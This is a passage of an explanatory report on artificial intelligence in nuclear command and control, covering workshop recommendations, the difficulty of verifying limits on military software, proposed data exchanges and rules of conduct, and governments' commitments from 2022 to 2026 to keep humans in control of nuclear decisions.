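In 2019 Scharre described AI systems as "narrow", meaning they could do only the tasks people had programmed or trained them to do. His example was AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players but reportedly played badly if the board size changed. He wrote that no system, or even group of systems, could match the flexibility of human intelligence. Spindel added that AI could not think over a decision and change it as people can.

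The description of AI as narrow is out of date, and so is Spindel's claim. As of late 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software, interpret images, do mathematical research and revise its answer as it works. In September 2025, Shanahan still judged language models too brittle and opaque for nuclear intelligence analysis, but the models have improved a great deal since then.

Most of the nuclear argument would still apply if AI were not narrow. The threat to submarines and mobile missiles grows as AI gets better, and so does the pressure to act quickly. A more capable system might recognize sunlight on clouds and give fewer false alarms, but there would still be no real nuclear attacks to test it on. Scharre also assumed that the machine worked flawlessly when he made his point about predelegation.

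One argument for keeping people involved depended on machines coping badly with new situations. The case for human control now has to rest more on who should make the decision and be accountable for it. A flexible machine might have reconsidered the order to attack during the Cuban missile crisis, as the American leaders did, but it would then have been deciding whether to go to war.

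## What did they propose, and what have governments done since?

The workshop participants mostly wanted groundwork, such as shared terms, better testing, training and more openness about new systems. No one who wrote a paper expected states to stop the military use of AI, and the writers disagreed about how much diplomacy could achieve. Since then, several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can verify these promises, and Russia has not clearly made the same promise. There is no known evidence that the workshop influenced any of these promises.

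### What the workshop favored

Melanie Sisson's summary in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs report lists a few recommendations. Participants wanted companies to agree on good programming practices, companies and governments to use test protocols, and governments to be open about new AI-based military capabilities. They thought engineers should learn more about international relations, and officials and officers should learn more about how AI works and where it is vulnerable.

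They also wanted industry, governments and diplomats to use the same terms. Much of what else they proposed depends on this. Two governments cannot usefully tell each other about their "autonomous" drones if one means drones that fly themselves to a point on a map and the other means ones that choose their own targets.

Another suggestion was to include companies in the committees that review weapons. A company's engineers may know about weaknesses that a military lawyer would miss, but they may also have a product to sell. Sisson did not mention this conflict of interest.

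Participants disagreed about whether existing international law could govern every military use of AI. Some doubted it, because they thought AI might fit badly into international humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces may fight, or that applying the law to AI could have unintended consequences. Sisson gave no examples and did not report the other side's reasons. Despite this disagreement, the group generally agreed that states would need a mixture of self-regulation, confidence-building measures and agreements between governments, and that the UN was a useful place to keep talking.

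The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association was more specific about the legal problems. It asked whether the manufacturer or the user should be responsible for damage done by an AI weapon, and how a state can tell that an attack is imminent. If a program estimates an 80 percent chance of an attack tomorrow, it is unclear whether striking first would count as self-defense. The association wanted states to discuss this threshold for using force and to define autonomous weapons in a way that distinguishes the autonomy of a mine from that of a drone or a missile.

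### Limits on software

Scharre thought it was probably impossible to keep countries from getting AI, because researchers publish their work openly and anyone can download many trained models. He thought limits on particular uses were more realistic. The treaties against land mines and cluster munitions don't restrict the underlying technology, but they ban states from producing, stockpiling or using the weapons. States made many treaties on industrial-age weapons in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, with mixed results.

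Scharre mainly doubted that limits could be verified. Inspectors can count ships and missiles, but a drone that waits for a human order may look exactly like one that does not. He thought states might still find ways to check some limits, though he named none. He considered safe design the best protection. Armed forces have their own reasons to want it, because a weapon that escapes their control or that an enemy can hack is of little use to them.

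Lin (2025), who organized the social media project with Loehrke, is more pessimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, published in the Texas National Security Review, Lin argues that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command and control would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites could detect a country building submarines and missile silos, but people develop AI indoors and mostly for civilian purposes. Inspectors would have to see the code actually running on a computer, and a government could easily disguise what the code was for. A government that signed would also be giving up useful technology without knowing whether its rivals had done the same.

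He therefore recommends that countries restrain themselves by favoring uses of AI where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, and someone can tell whether it was right. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets these criteria well, while recommending a course of action during a war meets them poorly.

The Chinese association also doubted that states would limit AI, partly for political reasons. It quoted a former vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, who expected an "algorithm race" between AI powers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on arms control during the Cold War, but the association thought an "algorithm-control" agreement unlikely given relations between the major powers. It still called a legal framework for military AI urgent. These positions are compatible because states can clarify how the laws of war apply to a weapon without agreeing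 to limit its software.

### Kozyulin's exchange of information

Kozyulin saw military AI as an improvement to existing weapons rather than a new type of weapon, so he thought traditional confidence-building measures might work. His model was the Vienna Document, an agreement under which European, North American and Central Asian states exchange data on their main conventional weapons and their plans to deploy them.

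He wanted states to publish similar data on new equipment that can operate without a crew on land, in the air, at sea or underwater. They would also share data on demonstrations of new remote-controlled and autonomous weapons, and give notice before certain military activities.

Suppose a country has twenty underwater drones and plans to base ten more at a northern port. It would publish both numbers, report its demonstration of the new model, and announce that twelve drones will exercise near the port in June. If a rival's admirals detect twelve drones on sonar that month, they have less reason to think a hunt for their submarines has begun, but if they detect thirty, they know something is wrong.

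This avoids part of the verification problem, because other countries can compare the notice with what they see. But it would reveal little about what the software does. An update could turn a seabed-mapping drone into one that follows submarines without changing the published numbers. The exchange would also omit programs that advise commanders or interpret warning data, although Kozyulin himself feared that software would take over the assessment of threats.

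### Promises of human control

Governments have since concentrated on who decides to use nuclear weapons, a point that is not among the workshop's recommendations. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) trace most of their commitments on this in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for SIPRI.

In a joint paper in July 2022, France, Britain and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They wrote the paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which recognizes them, China and Russia as nuclear powers. The word "informing" could extend the promise to early warning and intelligence, but Su and colleagues found that states had not fully explained which actions the promise covers.

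A narrow reading would offer little protection, since a leader could still depend entirely on a machine's information. Lin points to a false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer. The tape imitated the sensor data of a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI system combining that data would almost certainly have reported one. People needed information from outside the sensors to recognize the mistake, so a person who only approves the system's conclusion adds little safety.

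In September 2024, France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States were among the states that endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). The blueprint supports human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Pakistan's endorsement is notable because the country has not joined the Nonproliferation Treaty and has mostly discussed military AI without mentioning nuclear weapons.

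China made a similar commitment that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own published account of the meeting. The statement is narrower than the 2022 paper because it covers the decision but not the information used to make it. Ford (2026), a former senior American arms control official, calls the subject "low-hanging fruit" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* and thinks this is the last decision most leaders would want to give to a computer.

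The most recent commitment is also the vaguest. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is only the US side's spoken account. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

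Bessent's wording shows why a written text matters. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as referring to "any military decisions" that "SI" makes. SI, short for superintelligence, could cover far fewer systems than AI does. But "any military decisions" covers much more than nuclear weapons. It might rule out the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles, unless switching them on counts as human involvement.

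None of these four commitments lets other countries check compliance or sets up a data exchange like the one Kozyulin proposed.

Some governments without nuclear weapons were also wary of promising human control. The United States left a sentence about human control out of a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states feared the sentence would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Lin points out that the declaration also let each state decide what words like "responsible" and "appropriate" meant, a weakness the workshop participants would have recognized.

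### Russia's position

According to Su and colleagues, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI in nuclear decisions as of October 2025. The closest thing to a Russian statement came in December 2024, when Sergei Karakaev, commander of the country's land-based nuclear missile forces, said that replacing humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", partly because his forces had not fully studied AI even for some routine tasks. This is a judgment about the technology, so he could change it as the technology improves.

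Studies by Western institutes suggest that Russian experts broadly favor human control. But in UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has objected to discussing "forms and degrees of human involvement". Russia also considers it too early for rules on AI.

Russia may also have an older system to protect. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, apparently to launch its remaining nuclear missiles if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and contact with the General Staff was lost. Ford believes Perimeter is still in service. If so, Russia would face awkward questions about it if it made a firm promise of human control.

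One source, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), instead states that all five recognized nuclear powers had already made statements on human responsibility, alone or as a group of three. But it cites no Russian statement, and the SIPRI account is later and more detailed.

### Where to talk, and about what

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy document summarizes an online meeting held in June 2024. The center and the Strategic Foresight Group have brought together non-government experts from the five recognized nuclear powers since 2021. This series is closer to a standard Track 2 dialogue than the New York workshop was, because the nationalities are fixed and the 2024 meeting dealt only with AI in nuclear systems. Like Sisson, the conveners summarized the discussion without naming speakers, and they said their summary was not a consensus document.

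The experts thought any agreement to restrict AI in nuclear systems would be difficult. Governments were reluctant even to discuss the subject because of secrecy or competition, or because they believed the technology was immature or refused to admit any risk. But a joint declaration on human responsibility seemed achievable if the five governments kept it separate from their other disputes. The experts considered the five governments' regular talks the obvious place for it.

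Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, warned against adding AI to those talks. At a treaty meeting in Geneva in July 2024, people who disagreed about much else wanted to discuss AI, and supporters hoped that a shared worry would help governments cooperate. Rand feared that a state might instead refuse to discuss its command systems until its rivals cut the weapons that threaten its forces, which would leave both problems unsolved. Russia had already refused arms control talks by linking them to the war in Ukraine. Rand also thought that vague discussion would exaggerate what AI can do and encourage arms racing, a concern similar to the workshop participants' worry about alarmism.

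She instead proposed a separate forum where technical experts would discuss narrow topics, such as using AI to analyze satellite images for treaty verification. She acknowledged that the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, her model for the forum, had failed to agree on a definition of those weapons. That failure is a reason to start with smaller questions, and it suggests that agreeing on the shared terms the workshop wanted will take a long time.

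Su and colleagues partly answer both Rand and Lin by proposing practical steps, several of which do not require software inspections. Each country could review how its own nuclear systems, including their AI, might fail. Governments could adapt crisis hotlines and tell each other which features of AI they find most destabilizing.

They also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, which they consider easy to achieve since no country is thought to operate one yet. It looks harder than they suggest, because they would probably want the ban to cover aircraft and other systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, which again raises the problem of checking software. Russia would also have to accept limits on Poseidon, which they describe as autonomous.

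Rules of conduct are more promising. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent incidents between their forces at sea, and Su and colleagues suggest similar rules for military systems that use AI. If an uncrewed ship cuts across a destroyer's bow, the destroyer's crew can see the violation without knowing what software was steering the ship. Such rules would not help with AI inside a warning center. Other countries can't see what it does there, so each government would still have to restrain itself.
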